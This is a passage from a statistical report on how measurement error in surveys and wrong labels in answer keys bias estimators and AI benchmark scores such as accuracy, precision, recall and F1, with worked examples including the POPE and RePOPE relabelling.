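| 0 | 1 | 125 | 65 | 61 | 61 |
| 25 | 0.8 | 125 | 90 | 77 | 73.8 |
| 60 | 0.625 | 125 | 125 | 99.4 | 85 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 125 | 165 | 125 | 93 |
| 150 | 0.4 | 125 | 215 | 157 | 99.4 |

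With an exact X, the regression estimator is about as accurate as a plain mean from twice as many respondents. The ratio estimator loses its advantage over the plain mean at σ_v² = 60, and the regression estimator with a fixed slope loses it at σ_v² = 100. With a fitted slope, the regression estimator is still more accurate at σ_v² = 150, where it matches a plain mean from about a quarter more respondents.

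To see why the smaller slope is better, take the last row and suppose that x̄ comes out one point above μ_X. On average, only 0.4 of that point arises because the sample contains people with high true values of X. The other 0.6 is measurement error and carries no information about Y. The right adjustment is thus 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 points, which is exactly what the fitted slope makes. A fixed slope of 0.8 also "corrects" for the 0.6 points of error, and so transfers noise from X into the estimate of Y. The cost of using any other slope k is

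(σ_X² + σ_v²)(k − λβ)²

In the last row this is 250 × 0.48² = 57.6 for the fixed slope, which is the gap between 157 and 99.4. The same expression shows that the ratio estimator cannot do better than a fitted regression in large samples, and matches it only if R equals λβ.

The ratio estimator can, however, do better than a regression with a fixed slope. If R were 0.6 instead of 1, the ratio estimator's value would be 65 without noise in X, slightly worse than the regression's 61. At σ_v² = 150, its value would be 119, compared with 157 for the regression, because 0.6 is closer than the regression's slope of 0.8 to the ideal slope of 0.32.

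A fixed slope may come from an earlier survey with better measurements, or from correcting the fitted slope for attenuation. In the last row of the table, that correction would raise the MSE by more than half. Even an uncorrected slope can increase the MSE if it comes from data with a different amount of noise. For example, the slope fitted where σ_v² = 25 is 0.64. Using it where σ_v² = 150 adds 250 × 0.32² = 25.6 to the MSE, which brings the total to 125 and eliminates the gain over the plain mean.

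The fitted slope shrinks automatically, so nobody needs to know λ to use it. More elaborate estimators lack this advantage. Singh and colleagues propose several with tuning constants, and the best has an MSE of 6.8 on the spending data, about half that of the regression estimator. But the ideal constants depend on μ_Y, the mean that the survey is meant to find. Singh and Karpe's best estimators of ratios and products also need unknown quantities, which they suggest guessing from earlier rounds of a repeated survey. It is unclear how much of the gain would remain if the guess were poor.

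Fitting a slope increases the MSE in small samples because the fitted slope varies from sample to sample. If the recorded values follow a normal distribution, the MSE is multiplied by (n − 2)/(n − 3). With ten people, the 99.4 in the last row becomes 113.6, still below 125. The estimator has a lower MSE than the plain mean if the squared correlation between the recorded values exceeds 1/(n − 2). An auxiliary variable with a recorded correlation of 0.1 therefore helps only if n exceeds 102.

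Noise in Y does not change the ranking of the estimators, but it shrinks the relative differences between them. Raising σ_u² from 25 to 75 adds 50 to every entry in the table. At σ_v² = 25, this reduces the fitted regression's advantage over the plain mean from 41% to 29%.

Measurement error can also lead a statistician to understate the standard error. Singh and Karpe warn that the textbook formulas do this because they contain only the variances of the true values. For the ratio estimator at σ_v² = 25, these formulas would give 40 instead of 90, which makes the standard error one third too small. The mistake is easy to avoid when the errors are independent and classical, because variances calculated from the recorded data already include the noise.

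### When the errors in X and Y are correlated

The results so far assume that the errors u and v are uncorrelated. This is often unrealistic, since the same interviewer usually collects both variables and, as Singh and Garg point out, may have habits that affect both. They credit Shalabh and Tsai (2017) with the first study of how correlated errors affect the ratio and product estimators.

The covariance between the two sample means now contains a second part:

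Cov(ȳ, x̄) = [ρσ_Xσ_Y + cov(u, v)] / n

The ratio estimator's n × MSE therefore gains the term −2R·cov(u, v), which lowers the MSE if R is positive and the errors are positively correlated. For example, someone who exaggerates both this year's and last year's income pushes ȳ and x̄ up together, and dividing one by the other cancels part of the exaggeration.

In the American earnings data, the correlation between men's errors in consecutive years was 0.40. If the errors in the table's second row, where both error variances are 25, had the same correlation, their covariance would be 10 and the ratio estimator's value would fall from 90 to 70. The regression with a fitted slope would improve from 73.8 to 60.2. At a correlation above 0.5, the ratio estimator does better with the noisy X than with an exact X, which would give a value of 65. If the correlation were perfect, the errors would cancel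 entirely and the ratio estimator's value would be 40, the same as with no measurement error in either variable.

Singh and Garg apply the formula to the income and spending data, assuming an error correlation of 0.8 and a sample of four. The ratio estimator's MSE is 43.7, compared with 54.5 for uncorrelated errors of the same size and 40.5 for exact measurements. The correlation therefore removes about three quarters of the MSE that measurement error would otherwise add. A sample of four is very small for a large-sample formula, so the figures are best read as an illustration of the algebra.

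Negative correlations have the opposite effect. With a correlation of −0.8 in the table's second row, the ratio estimator's value rises to 130, making it worse than the plain mean. Without errors in Y, it would have been much better, at 65 against the plain mean's 100. So the rule that noise in Y cannot change the ranking depends on the errors being uncorrelated.

The guarantee for the fitted slope is more robust. A slope fitted to recorded data tends to cov(x, y)/var(x), and the regression estimator then has

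n × MSE = var(y) − cov(x, y)²/var(x)

where all three quantities refer to recorded values. The subtracted term can't be negative, so in large samples the estimator is at least as good as the plain mean. This remains true if the errors are correlated with each other, and even if they depend on the true values, as they did in the wage surveys.

Errors can also be correlated between people. Marella, in *The effect of measurement errors on the calibrated weights*, models a survey in which one interviewer questions everyone in a district, so errors within the district tend to be correlated. If an interviewer questions N people and any two of their errors have a correlation of r, the error variance of the district's total is 1 + (N − 1)r times what it would be with independent errors. For 50 people and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.98. Dividing σ_v² by the number of respondents, as every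 formula above does, would then understate this part of the variance by about half. Hiring more interviewers would reduce it, but having the same interviewers question more people would do little.

### Errors that do not average zero

Every result in this section, including the guarantee for the fitted slope, assumes that the errors in both variables average zero. If they do not, an estimator with slope k has a bias of about

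E(u) − k·E(v)

Marella studied errors in X alone, for a common form of the regression estimator in which statisticians reweight the sample until its total for X matches an official figure. The resulting bias is roughly the slope times the gap between the true total and the total that the same interviewers would record if they questioned the whole population. Suppose that X and Y in the table's second row both have a mean of 100, and that respondents understate X by 2 on average. The sample mean of X is then too low by 2 on average, and the fitted slope of 0.64 raises the estimate of Y by 1.28 too much. With 100 people, the adjusted estimate has a variance of 0.74 and a squared bias of 1.64, for an MSE of 2.38, compared with 1.25 for the plain mean. With 1,000 people, the MSEs are 1.71 and 0.125, so the adjusted estimate's MSE is almost 14 times as large.

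The bias comes from a mismatch between the sample values and the known mean. If both come from the same flawed process, Marella notes, the bias disappears and only precision suffers. The same is true of Shalabh and Dhar's outdated census figures. Suppose every district has grown by 25% since the census. The old figures are then 80% of the current ones, both in the sample and nationally, so the ratio μ_X/x̄ is unchanged. But a statistician who combined old district figures with a current national mean would overestimate Y by 25%. For the same reason, a lenient machine judge need not bias an estimate of accuracy, provided it is equally lenient on the sample and the large pool of answers.

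Some published examples of correlated errors are really systematic errors, which shift many values in the same direction. *On study of correlated measurement errors*, by Bhushan and Kumar, mentions faulty laboratory equipment that makes blood tests read too high, and companies across an industry that overstate their revenue. The term −2R·cov(u, v) does not describe the effect of such errors, because it covers only how errors vary around an average of zero.

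An average error in Y is harder to deal with, since E(u) enters the bias of all the estimators in full. A suitable error in X could offset it. The German respondents understated their wages by about 7.3%. If they had understated the previous year's wages by the same proportion, both sample means would be 7.3% too low, and the ratio estimator would cancel the bias completely. A regression with a shrunken slope would cancel only part of it. Such cancellation would be luck, because the recorded data alone do not show whether the two biases match. When E(v) = 0, as with an exact X, the bias is E(u), the same as for the plain mean. Benchmark scores have this problem when a model loses more marks than it gains from wrong labels, and adding a well-measured auxiliary variable will not remove the bias.

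## Accuracy when label errors are unrelated to model errors

Wrong labels cause correct answers to be marked wrong and sometimes cause wrong answers to be marked correct. If the label errors are unrelated to the model's errors, a short formula gives the net effect. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, studied this case for a labeller with a known error rate. Little work has followed. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, lists only four earlier studies of testing with unreliable labels, far fewer than on training with them.

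### The accuracy formula

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 multiple-choice items with four options each, 50 of the items have wrong labels, and a model's true accuracy is 90%. If label errors are unrelated to the model's errors, the model is 90% accurate on both the correctly and the wrongly labelled items. It earns 855 marks on the 950 correctly labelled items. On the other 50, it answers 45 correctly and earns nothing for them. Each of its 5 wrong answers earns a mark if it matches the wrong label. With three wrong options, this happens a third of the time, which adds about 1.7 marks. The observed accuracy is therefore 85.7%.

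The coincidence probability, κ, is the chance that a wrong model answer equals a wrong recorded label when the two are unrelated. The model earns marks from correct answers on correctly labelled items and from coincidences on mislabelled ones:

ã = (1 − η)a + κη(1 − a)

Collecting the terms in a gives

ã = κη + (1 − η − κη)a

For label errors to be unrelated to model errors, the model must be as accurate on mislabelled items as on the rest, and its wrong answers must match the wrong labels no more often than chance. Typing errors in the answer key come close to meeting both conditions. Labelling errors caused by a misleading question may not, since the same question could mislead the model.

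The value of κ depends on the answer format. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so κ = 1 and ã = η + (1 − 2η)a. With K options and label errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, κ = 1/(K − 1). Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, derived this case in terms of error rates:

observed error = η + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × true error

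This algebra comes from research on training models with noisy labels, but it also applies to scoring their answers. When the answers are open-ended, such as a number or a name, and the errors are unrelated, a wrong answer almost never matches a wrong label, so κ is close to 0 and ã ≈ (1 − η)a.

The table gives observed accuracy for a label error rate of 5%.

| True accuracy | Two classes (κ = 1) | Four options (κ = 1/3) | Open-ended (κ = 0) |
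|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 48.3% | 47.5% |
| 80% | 77.0% | 76.3% | 76.0% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 85.7% | 85.5% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

κ hardly matters for accurate models, because they give few wrong answers that could match a wrong label. Raising κ from 0 to 1 adds only half a point to the score of a 90% model. This is convenient, since κ is hard to know exactly. For example, on a four-option test, the model's mistakes and the key's mistakes might both fall on the three wrong options in the proportions 70, 20 and 10%. κ is then 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, compared with 0.33 for evenly spread mistakes, but the 90% model's score rises only from 85.7% to 85.8%.

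Gains and losses balance when a = κ/(1 + κ), which is 50% for two classes and 25% for four evenly used options. These are the accuracies of random guessing, so every model that does better than guessing loses marks on average, and the best models lose the most.

The effect looks larger in terms of error rates. *A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels* (Randall and Heisenberg, 2026) quotes a case from Lam and Stork in which a classifier has a true error rate of 6% and 1% of the test labels are wrong, which makes the reported error rate about 15% higher than the true one. The two-class formula gives the same result, since 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.06 = 0.0688. For a model with a true error rate of 2% on a test with 5% wrong labels, the observed error rate is 6.8%, more than three times the true one.

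### The score ceiling

A perfect model scores 1 − η in every column of the table, because a correct answer never matches a wrong label. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved that no classifier can have a higher expected score if the recorded label depends on the item only through its true label, and items of each true class get the correct label more often than any particular wrong one. The label errors need not be evenly spread.

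Some benchmarks now come with an estimate of their ceiling. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, estimates its label accuracy at 97.1%. Labels on which two sources agreed were 99.3% accurate, and disputed ones were 93.5% accurate. The best model scores 86.1%, so label errors are not yet the main limit on its score. If the label errors are unrelated to the model's errors, the two-class formula puts its true accuracy at about 88.4%. The ceiling is uncertain because it rests on 197 clips judged by one listener, who got three wrong at first.

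A score well above the ceiling shows that the independence assumption has failed. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a large collection of scanned documents that models sort by type, found about 10.5% of the labels wrong. Under independence, the highest expected score would be 89.5%, yet one model scores 98.8%. If the test pages have the same label error rate as the whole collection, the model must have reproduced the wrong label on at least about 89% of the mislabelled pages. Memorization may partly explain this, since about 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data.

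A score below the ceiling is weaker evidence. It is expected if model errors are independent of label errors, but a model that repeats some of the answer key's errors can also score below the ceiling if it makes enough errors of its own.

### Comparing models

The formula is a straight line in a, so subtracting one model's score from another's removes the constant κη:

ã₁ − ã₂ = (1 − η − κη)(a₁ − a₂)

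On a given test, label errors shrink the expected gap in accuracy between any two models by the same factor. With 5% wrong labels, the factor is 0.90 for two classes, 0.93 for four options and 0.95 for open-ended answers. In the two-class case, models with true accuracies of 92% and 90% have expected scores of 87.8% and 86%, a gap of 1.8 points instead of 2.

Label errors shrink relative improvements more than absolute ones. If a new model halves the true error rate from 10% to 5%, the observed rate falls from 14% to 9.5%, a reduction of only 32%.

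The order of the models stays the same in expectation as long as the factor is positive. For K evenly used options, the factor is positive when η < (K − 1)/K, which is the condition in Ghosh and colleagues' theorem. Few benchmarks come close to violating it. A particular answer key can still reverse the order by chance, just as one wrong label separated three equally accurate models in the ten-item test at the start of this report.

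The models must also be scored on the same answer key. In the two-class case, a model with a true accuracy of 90% has an expected score of 86% on the original key, while one with a true accuracy of 87% has an expected score of 87% on a fully corrected key. A leaderboard that mixed scores from the two keys would tend to rank the worse model higher.

Label errors must also be equally common among the items each model gets wrong. Chen and colleagues conclude from their theorem that developers can reliably choose between models using noisy labels. But the theorem guarantees only that a perfect model scores highest and that a model scoring close to the ceiling is close to perfect. Two imperfect models can be ranked in the wrong order even when both of the theorem's conditions hold. Suppose half the items in a two-class test are truly positive, and the answer key labels 20% of these negative but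 labels every truly negative item correctly. Model A errs on 10% of the truly negative items and none of the positive ones. Model B errs on 12% of the truly positive items and none of the negative ones.

| | True accuracy | Expected observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 85.0% |
| Model B | 94% | 86.4% |

Model B benefits because its mistakes are on the positive items, where the labels are unreliable. A mistake on a positive item lowers the score by only 0.6 marks on average (0.8 marks for a correct answer less 0.2 for a wrong one), whereas a mistake on a negative item lowers it by a full mark. The overall label error rate is 10%, and a formula that used only this average would not show the reversal.

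Smaller gaps also take more items to detect. Wang finds that leading evaluations often have low statistical power, so they are likely to miss real differences, and recommends comparing models item by item on the same questions. Suppose the true gap between two models is one point, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the items. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about 7,800 items if all labels are correct. If 5% of the labels are wrong, this rises to about 8,300 for open-ended answers and 9,700 for two classes. The increase is larger for two classes because, when the models disagree on a mislabelled item, the wrong model gets the mark, whereas with open-ended answers neither model gets it and the item is only wasted.

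### Why the error is not classical

The marking error u, which is the observed mark minus the true one, averages −η for correct answers and +κη for wrong ones. Its overall mean is therefore

E(u) = κη(1 − a) − ηa

For a 90% model on a two-class test with 5% wrong labels, the average error in measured accuracy is 0.5 − 4.5 = −4 percentage points. Two of the classical conditions fail even though the label errors are unrelated to the model's errors. *Misclassification In Binary Choice Models*, a US Census Bureau working paper, also notes that errors in two-valued survey variables are necessarily non-classical.

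The negative relation between u and Y also lowers the variance of the observed marks, as it did for the American men's recorded earnings. For the 90% model the variance is 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.120, but it would be 0.138 if errors of the same size were unrelated to Y.

A larger benchmark does not remove the bias, and it makes the usual error bars more misleading. With 100 items, this model's score has a standard error of 3.5 points, and a 95% confidence interval contains the true accuracy about 79% of the time. With 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.1 points, and the interval contains the true accuracy less than 5% of the time, because it has narrowed around 86%, the rate at which the model agrees with the key.

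An evaluator who knows η and κ can reverse the formula:

a = (ã − κη) / (1 − η − κη)

An observed 86% then becomes 90%. If the evaluator assumed a label error rate of 3% instead of 5%, the result would be 88.3%, so the correction depends on an accurate estimate of η. It also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by a number below 1. Lam and Stork measured this loss of precision by the number of noisy items that carry as much information as one correctly labelled item, and called the loss surprisingly low at realistic error rates. For a true error rate of 6% and 1% wrong labels, their formula gives 1.2 noisy items. The number is highest for models that have nearly solved a benchmark. With 5% wrong labels, it is 1.65 for a model with a true accuracy of 90% and 6.9 for one with a true accuracy of 99%, because nearly all the variation in the second model's marks comes from the labels.

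### When accuracy is the outcome of a regression

Unlike classical errors in an outcome, wrong labels bias a regression slope. Suppose a researcher wants to know how question length affects a model's accuracy, which is truly 95% on short questions and 75% on long ones. If 5% of the labels in each group are wrong on a two-class test, the expected scores are 90.5% and 72.5%, so the effect of length appears to be 18 percentage points instead of 20.

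Economists know this result from surveys. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* credits Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998) with showing that observed effects differ from true ones in proportion to the sum of the two misclassification probabilities, if the errors are unrelated to the explanatory variables. In a benchmark, these probabilities are η for correct answers and κη for wrong ones, so the observed effect is 1 − η − κη times the true one. If long questions had more wrong labels than short ones, the condition would fail, and part of the apparent effect of length would come from errors in the answer key.

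### Steeper slopes across models

The bias goes the other way when accuracy is the predictor. Suppose that real-world performance, Z, rises with true accuracy across models, so that Z = α + βa plus unrelated variation. A researcher who regresses Z on observed accuracy from a very large benchmark gets the slope

β / (1 − η − κη)

With 5% of labels wrong, the slope is 1.11β for two classes, 1.07β for four options and 1.05β for open-ended answers. Classical error in a predictor would instead shrink the slope toward zero.

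The difference arises because all the models are scored against the same wrong labels. Classical errors raise or lower each model's score independently, which spreads the scores out, whereas wrong labels move every score towards the accuracy of guessing, which brings the scores closer together. The same rise in Z then occurs over a narrower range of scores, so the fitted slope is steeper. In the earlier example with four observations, the predictor values were −1, −1, 1, 1 and the outcomes were −2, −2, 2, 2. Shrinking the predictor values to −0.9, −0.9, 0.9, 0.9 raises the fitted slope from 2 to 7.2/3.24 = 2.22.

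Real benchmarks have both this squeezing and the sampling error that flattens slopes. Suppose again that the models' true accuracies are around 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that β = 1. As in the earlier table of reliability ratios, the calculation treats sampling errors as independent between models.

| Items | Slope with correct labels | Slope with 5% wrong labels (two classes) |
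|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 400 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.11 |

At 100 items, wrong labels make the slope slightly flatter, because sampling error is large compared with the differences between models, which the wrong labels shrink. At about 790 items the two biases cancel. With more items the slope is too steep, and it gets steeper as items are added. A researcher who corrected only for attenuation would divide the slope by the reliability of the scores and get 1.11 at any benchmark size.

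The squeezing does not change the correlation between Z and accuracy on a very large benchmark, because a linear change of scale leaves correlation the same. It also does not harm forecasts, as long as the new model is scored with the same key. If the developers correct the key and a model then scores 90%, the old regression line will give it the forecast for a model with a true accuracy of 94.4%, which overestimates its real-world performance.

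### Numerical predictions

Benchmarks that ask for a quantity, such as a temperature or a price, are closer to the classical model. The recorded label is Y + u, where Y is now the true quantity, and a model's prediction differs from Y by e. It differs from the recorded label by e − u, and squaring this gives e² − 2eu + u². If u averages zero and is unrelated to e, the middle term averages zero, so

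observed mean squared error = true mean squared error + σ_u²

Label noise raises every model's mean squared error by the same amount, so gaps in mean squared error keep their full size, unlike gaps in accuracy. The order of the models is again the same in expectation. Relative improvements shrink, however. A fall in the true error from 4 to 3 is an improvement of 25%, but with σ_u² = 4 the observed error falls from 8 to 7, an improvement of 12.5%.

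Even a perfect model has an observed error of σ_u², so σ_u² is a floor on observed error, corresponding to the ceiling on accuracy. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) derives a similar limit for models that grade essays, using quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements most. On two benchmark datasets, recent models often agreed with the recorded grades better than two human raters agreed with each other, but stayed below the limit. This can happen because a comparison between two raters contains both raters' errors. If each rater's grades have a reliability of 0.8 and the raters are equally strict, their agreement is about 0.80, whereas a model that always gave the true grade would reach about 0.89 with either of them.

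Numerical labels lose these properties if their errors do not average zero. Suppose the recorded values are 1 unit too high on average. Model A is unbiased and has a true mean squared error of 3. Model B's predictions are also 1 unit too high on average, and its true mean squared error is 3.5. Before adding the σ_u² common to both models, the observed errors are 4 for A and 2.5 for B. The worse model appears better because it shares the labels' bias.

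Gross mistakes, such as a lost decimal point, are another departure from the textbook case. Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, studied datasets that software compiles from scientific papers. They simulated a literature on 400 materials, with about 1,300 reported values, and corrupted 15% of the values with wrong units, misread digits, mix-ups between materials and similar errors. They trained one model on all the reports and another on automatically cleaned reports, and tested both on materials left out of training. The scores are mean absolute errors in powers of ten, averaged over ten simulated literatures.

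| | Trained on all reports | Trained on cleaned reports | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error against true values | 0.175 | 0.136 | 22% |
| Error against uncleaned test values | 0.319 | 0.269 | 16% |

An error of 0.175 means that predictions are typically off by a factor of about 1.5. The factor appears to be 2.1 when predictions are compared with the uncleaned values. The benefit of cleaning looked smaller, as the theory predicts, and the results varied three to five times as much from one simulated literature to the next.

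However, the absolute gap between the models grew from 0.039 to 0.050. Unrelated label errors would normally narrow a gap in mean absolute error, because a model's own error hardly matters when the recorded value is very wrong. Something else must have contributed, possibly the greater weight that materials with many reports receive when the test uses individual reports.

Squared error would probably have hidden more of the improvement. Manoj and colleagues note that a value off by three powers of ten adds 9 to the sum of squared errors, about as much as 5,000 correct reports add through ordinary scatter. Unit mistakes, which shifted values by one or three powers of ten, made up 18% of the injected errors, or 2.7% of all values. If the two sizes were equally common, they would add 0.135 to the mean squared error. If prediction errors were normally distributed, the models' true mean squared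 errors would be about 0.048 and 0.029. Adding 0.135 to both would make a 40% improvement look like one of about 10%.

Manoj and colleagues chose the mix of errors to resemble their own database of optical materials, but they did not estimate it from that database. The percentages depend on this choice, though the advice to clean the test data before measuring a model does not.

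## Precision, recall and other scores that are ratios

Accuracy is a poor measure for models that look for something rare. If 2% of a chatbot's answers contain a hallucination (a made-up fact), a detector that never reports one is 98% accurate. Evaluators of such models therefore use scores that focus on the positive items, the ones the model is meant to find. A model flags an item when it predicts that the item is positive.

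- Precision is the share of flagged items that are positive.
- Recall is the share of positive items that the model flags. Medical researchers call it sensitivity. Its counterpart, specificity, is the share of negative items that the model leaves unflagged.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either of them is low.
- AUC applies to models that give each item a number instead of a yes or no. It is the chance that a random positive item gets a higher number than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The name stands for "area under the curve". The curve in question, the ROC curve, plots recall against the share of negative items flagged as the threshold for flagging varies.

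### Two counts from one sample

Precision and recall have the same numerator:

precision = flagged positives / all flagged items

recall = flagged positives / all positives

F1 = 2 × flagged positives / (all flagged items + all positives)

*Statistical Formulas for F Measures* (2020) writes precision and recall as ratios of two means. The survey ratio estimator also uses a ratio of two means, but it does so to estimate the mean of Y, whereas here the goal is to estimate the ratio itself.

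Like the ratio estimator, estimates of these scores are slightly biased in small samples, and for recall this bias can matter when positives are rare. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes a document search with a true recall of 0.25 where the estimates average 0.31.

Classical errors would leave the ratio unbiased in a large sample, but wrong labels usually change the counts in one direction. They affect only the numerator of precision, because the denominator is the number of items the model flagged. Recall uses the labels in both counts, so a negative item wrongly labelled positive always adds one to the denominator, but adds one to the numerator only if the model flags it.

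### Observed precision and recall

Precision, recall and other ratio scores require two label error rates instead of one, because the two kinds of label error affect them differently. Let η₊ be the share of truly positive items labelled negative, and η₋ the share of truly negative items labelled positive.

The two rates can differ widely. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) compared automatic hallucination labels with human labels for 900 answers. Many automatic methods check an answer against a short reference, so they label a correct answer as a hallucination if it adds a true detail missing from the reference. This makes η₋ large. Asking the judges whether an answer was factually correct, rather than whether it matched the reference, reduced the problem for most pairs of judge and answering model.

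Let π be the share of items that are truly positive, r the true recall, p the true precision and f the share of truly negative items that the model flags. Suppose also that label errors and model errors are independent given the true label. Among truly positive items, the model then flags the mislabelled ones as often as the others, and the same holds among truly negative items. Items that are both flagged and labelled positive come from two sources:

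π(1 − η₊)r + (1 − π)η₋f

Dividing by the share of flagged items, πr + (1 − π)f, gives the observed precision. A share p of the flagged items is truly positive, so the result simplifies to

observed precision = (1 − η₊)p + η₋(1 − p)

Dividing instead by the share of items labelled positive gives the observed recall:

observed recall = [π(1 − η₊)r + (1 − π)η₋f] / [π(1 − η₊) + (1 − π)η₋]

Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives the same formula for medical tests. It is easier to read as a weighted average. If w is the share of recorded positives that are truly positive, then

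observed recall = wr + (1 − w)f

A perfect model has r = 1 and f = 0, so its observed precision is 1 − η₊ and its observed recall is w. Missed positives in the answer key therefore limit precision, and false positives in the key limit recall.

### A rare class

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items, of which 2% are positive. The key labels every positive item correctly but labels 1% of the negative items as positive. The model has a recall of 95% and a specificity of 99%.

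| | Scored with true labels | Scored with recorded labels |
|---|---|---|
| Positive items | 200 | 298 |
| Flagged items | 288 | 288 |
| Flagged positives | 190 | 191 |
| Precision | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| Recall | 95.0% | 64.1% |
| F1 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy | 98.9% | 98.0% |

The key wrongly marks 98 items as positive, a third of all its positives. The model correctly leaves 97 of them unflagged, but each one counts as a miss. Precision barely changes because the model flags only one of the 98. Even a perfect model would have an observed recall of only 67%, a drop of 33 points, while the sampling error of a recall based on 200 positives is about 1.5 points.

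If the key instead labeled 10% of the positives as negative and contained no other errors, recall would stay at 95% and precision would fall from 66.0% to 59.4%.

A model can have low precision on a rare class even when the labels are correct. The model above has a true precision of only 66%, because flagging 1% of the negatives gives it one false positive for every two true positives. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, calculate the effect of class rarity on the scores of an expert who agrees with the majority of colleagues 90% of the time. If 1% of cases are positive, the expert's precision is about 8% and the F1 is 0.15. Precision and recall swap when the key and the model swap roles, so a perfect model scored against this one expert would have a precision of 90% and a recall of about 8%.

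Elangovan and colleagues also compared three radiologists with the majority view of five others on 500 chest X-rays. On cases where the five agreed almost completely, the three averaged 95% accuracy. Their F1 averaged 0.89 for findings present in at least a tenth of these cases, but 0.71 when four rarer findings were included.

### How the share of positives changes the error

Recall depends on how common positives are only if the key is imperfect, because w then falls as positives become rarer. The table uses the same model and label error rates as the rare-class example and changes only the share of positives.

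| Share of positives | Precision: true → observed | Recall: true → observed | F1: true → observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% → 99.0% | 95% → 94.1% | 0.97 → 0.96 |
| 10% | 91.3% → 91.4% | 95% → 87.2% | 0.93 → 0.89 |
| 2% | 66.0% → 66.3% | 95% → 64.1% | 0.78 → 0.65 |
| 0.5% | 32.3% → 33.0% | 95% → 32.4% | 0.48 → 0.33 |

Measured recall can thus differ between a balanced benchmark and realistic data even when only the share of positives differs. The hallucination data of Valjakka and colleagues are close to balanced, since people judged 38 to 51% of each model's answers to be hallucinations. If 45% of items are positive and the answer key mislabels 10% of the negatives, 11% of the items it labels positive are actually negative. If only 2% of items were positive, that figure would be 83%.

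Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, used simulations to study how the size and direction of the error vary. The simulations scored a classifier with 80% recall and specificity against reference labels with error rates of 2%, 10% or 18% in both classes, while the share of positives ranged from 1% to 99%. When the label errors were independent of the classifier's errors, measured recall was always too low, most of all when positives were rare. Measured specificity was also too low, mainly when positives were common. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* reports the same trends for medical tests.

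Label errors can raise or lower observed precision. By the formula above, they raise it if true precision is below η₋/(η₊ + η₋) and lower it if true precision is above that threshold. When both error rates are equal, the threshold is 50%, which Foody's classifier reaches when 20% of items are positive. In an example with 1,000 items, 10% positives and 10% label errors, precision appears to be 35% (90/260) instead of 31% (80/260), and recall appears to be 50% (90/180) instead of 80%. With 30% positives, the formulas give an observed precision of 61%, slightly below the true 63%. Foody concludes that independent errors always lower precision, but the simulations contradict this.

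The noisy labels also give the wrong share of positives, 18% rather than 10% in the same example. In Foody's simulations, all the scores were too high when the label errors instead fell on the items that the classifier got wrong.

### When label errors reorder models

Independent label errors don't change how models rank on precision as long as η₊ + η₋ is below 1, because observed precision then rises linearly with true precision. They can change how models rank on recall. In the rare-class example, a second model with a lower true recall of 94% that flags 5% of the negatives would have an observed recall of 64.7%, above the first model's 64.1%, because it flags more of the negatives mislabelled as positive.

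Label errors can also reverse how models rank on F1. A cautious model with a recall of 70% and a specificity of 99.9% has a true F1 of 0.80, slightly better than the first model's 0.78. On the recorded labels, it scores 0.63 and the first model scores 0.65. False positives in the key favour models that flag readily. A cautious model matches fewer of these errors by chance, and it flags fewer items, so the extra recorded positives increase its F1 denominator proportionally more.

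A similar pattern appears in POPE, a benchmark that tests whether vision-language models report objects that are not in an image. Its most common version uses 500 images from the MSCOCO dataset and asks six questions about each, such as whether it contains a chair. According to MSCOCO's labels, the answer is "yes" to three of the questions and "no" to the other three. The three variants share the "yes" questions but differ in how the absent objects are chosen.

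In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel the images by consensus. Of the "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. The false "yes" labels often involved look-alikes, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, while the false "no" labels came from objects that were hard to see. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models on the original and revised versions. The table shows averages over the three variants.

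| Model | "Yes" answers on POPE | Precision: POPE → RePOPE | Recall: POPE → RePOPE | F1: POPE → RePOPE | F1 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 87.1% → 84.8% | 93.5% → 99.0% | 90.1% → 91.3% | 1 → 10 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 93.9% → 93.1% | 86.3% → 95.3% | 89.9% → 94.2% | 3 → 1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 83.1% → 93.4% | 88.7% → 94.1% | 12 → 2 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 96.8% → 96.0% | 79.7% → 90.1% | 87.4% → 92.9% | 14 → 4 |

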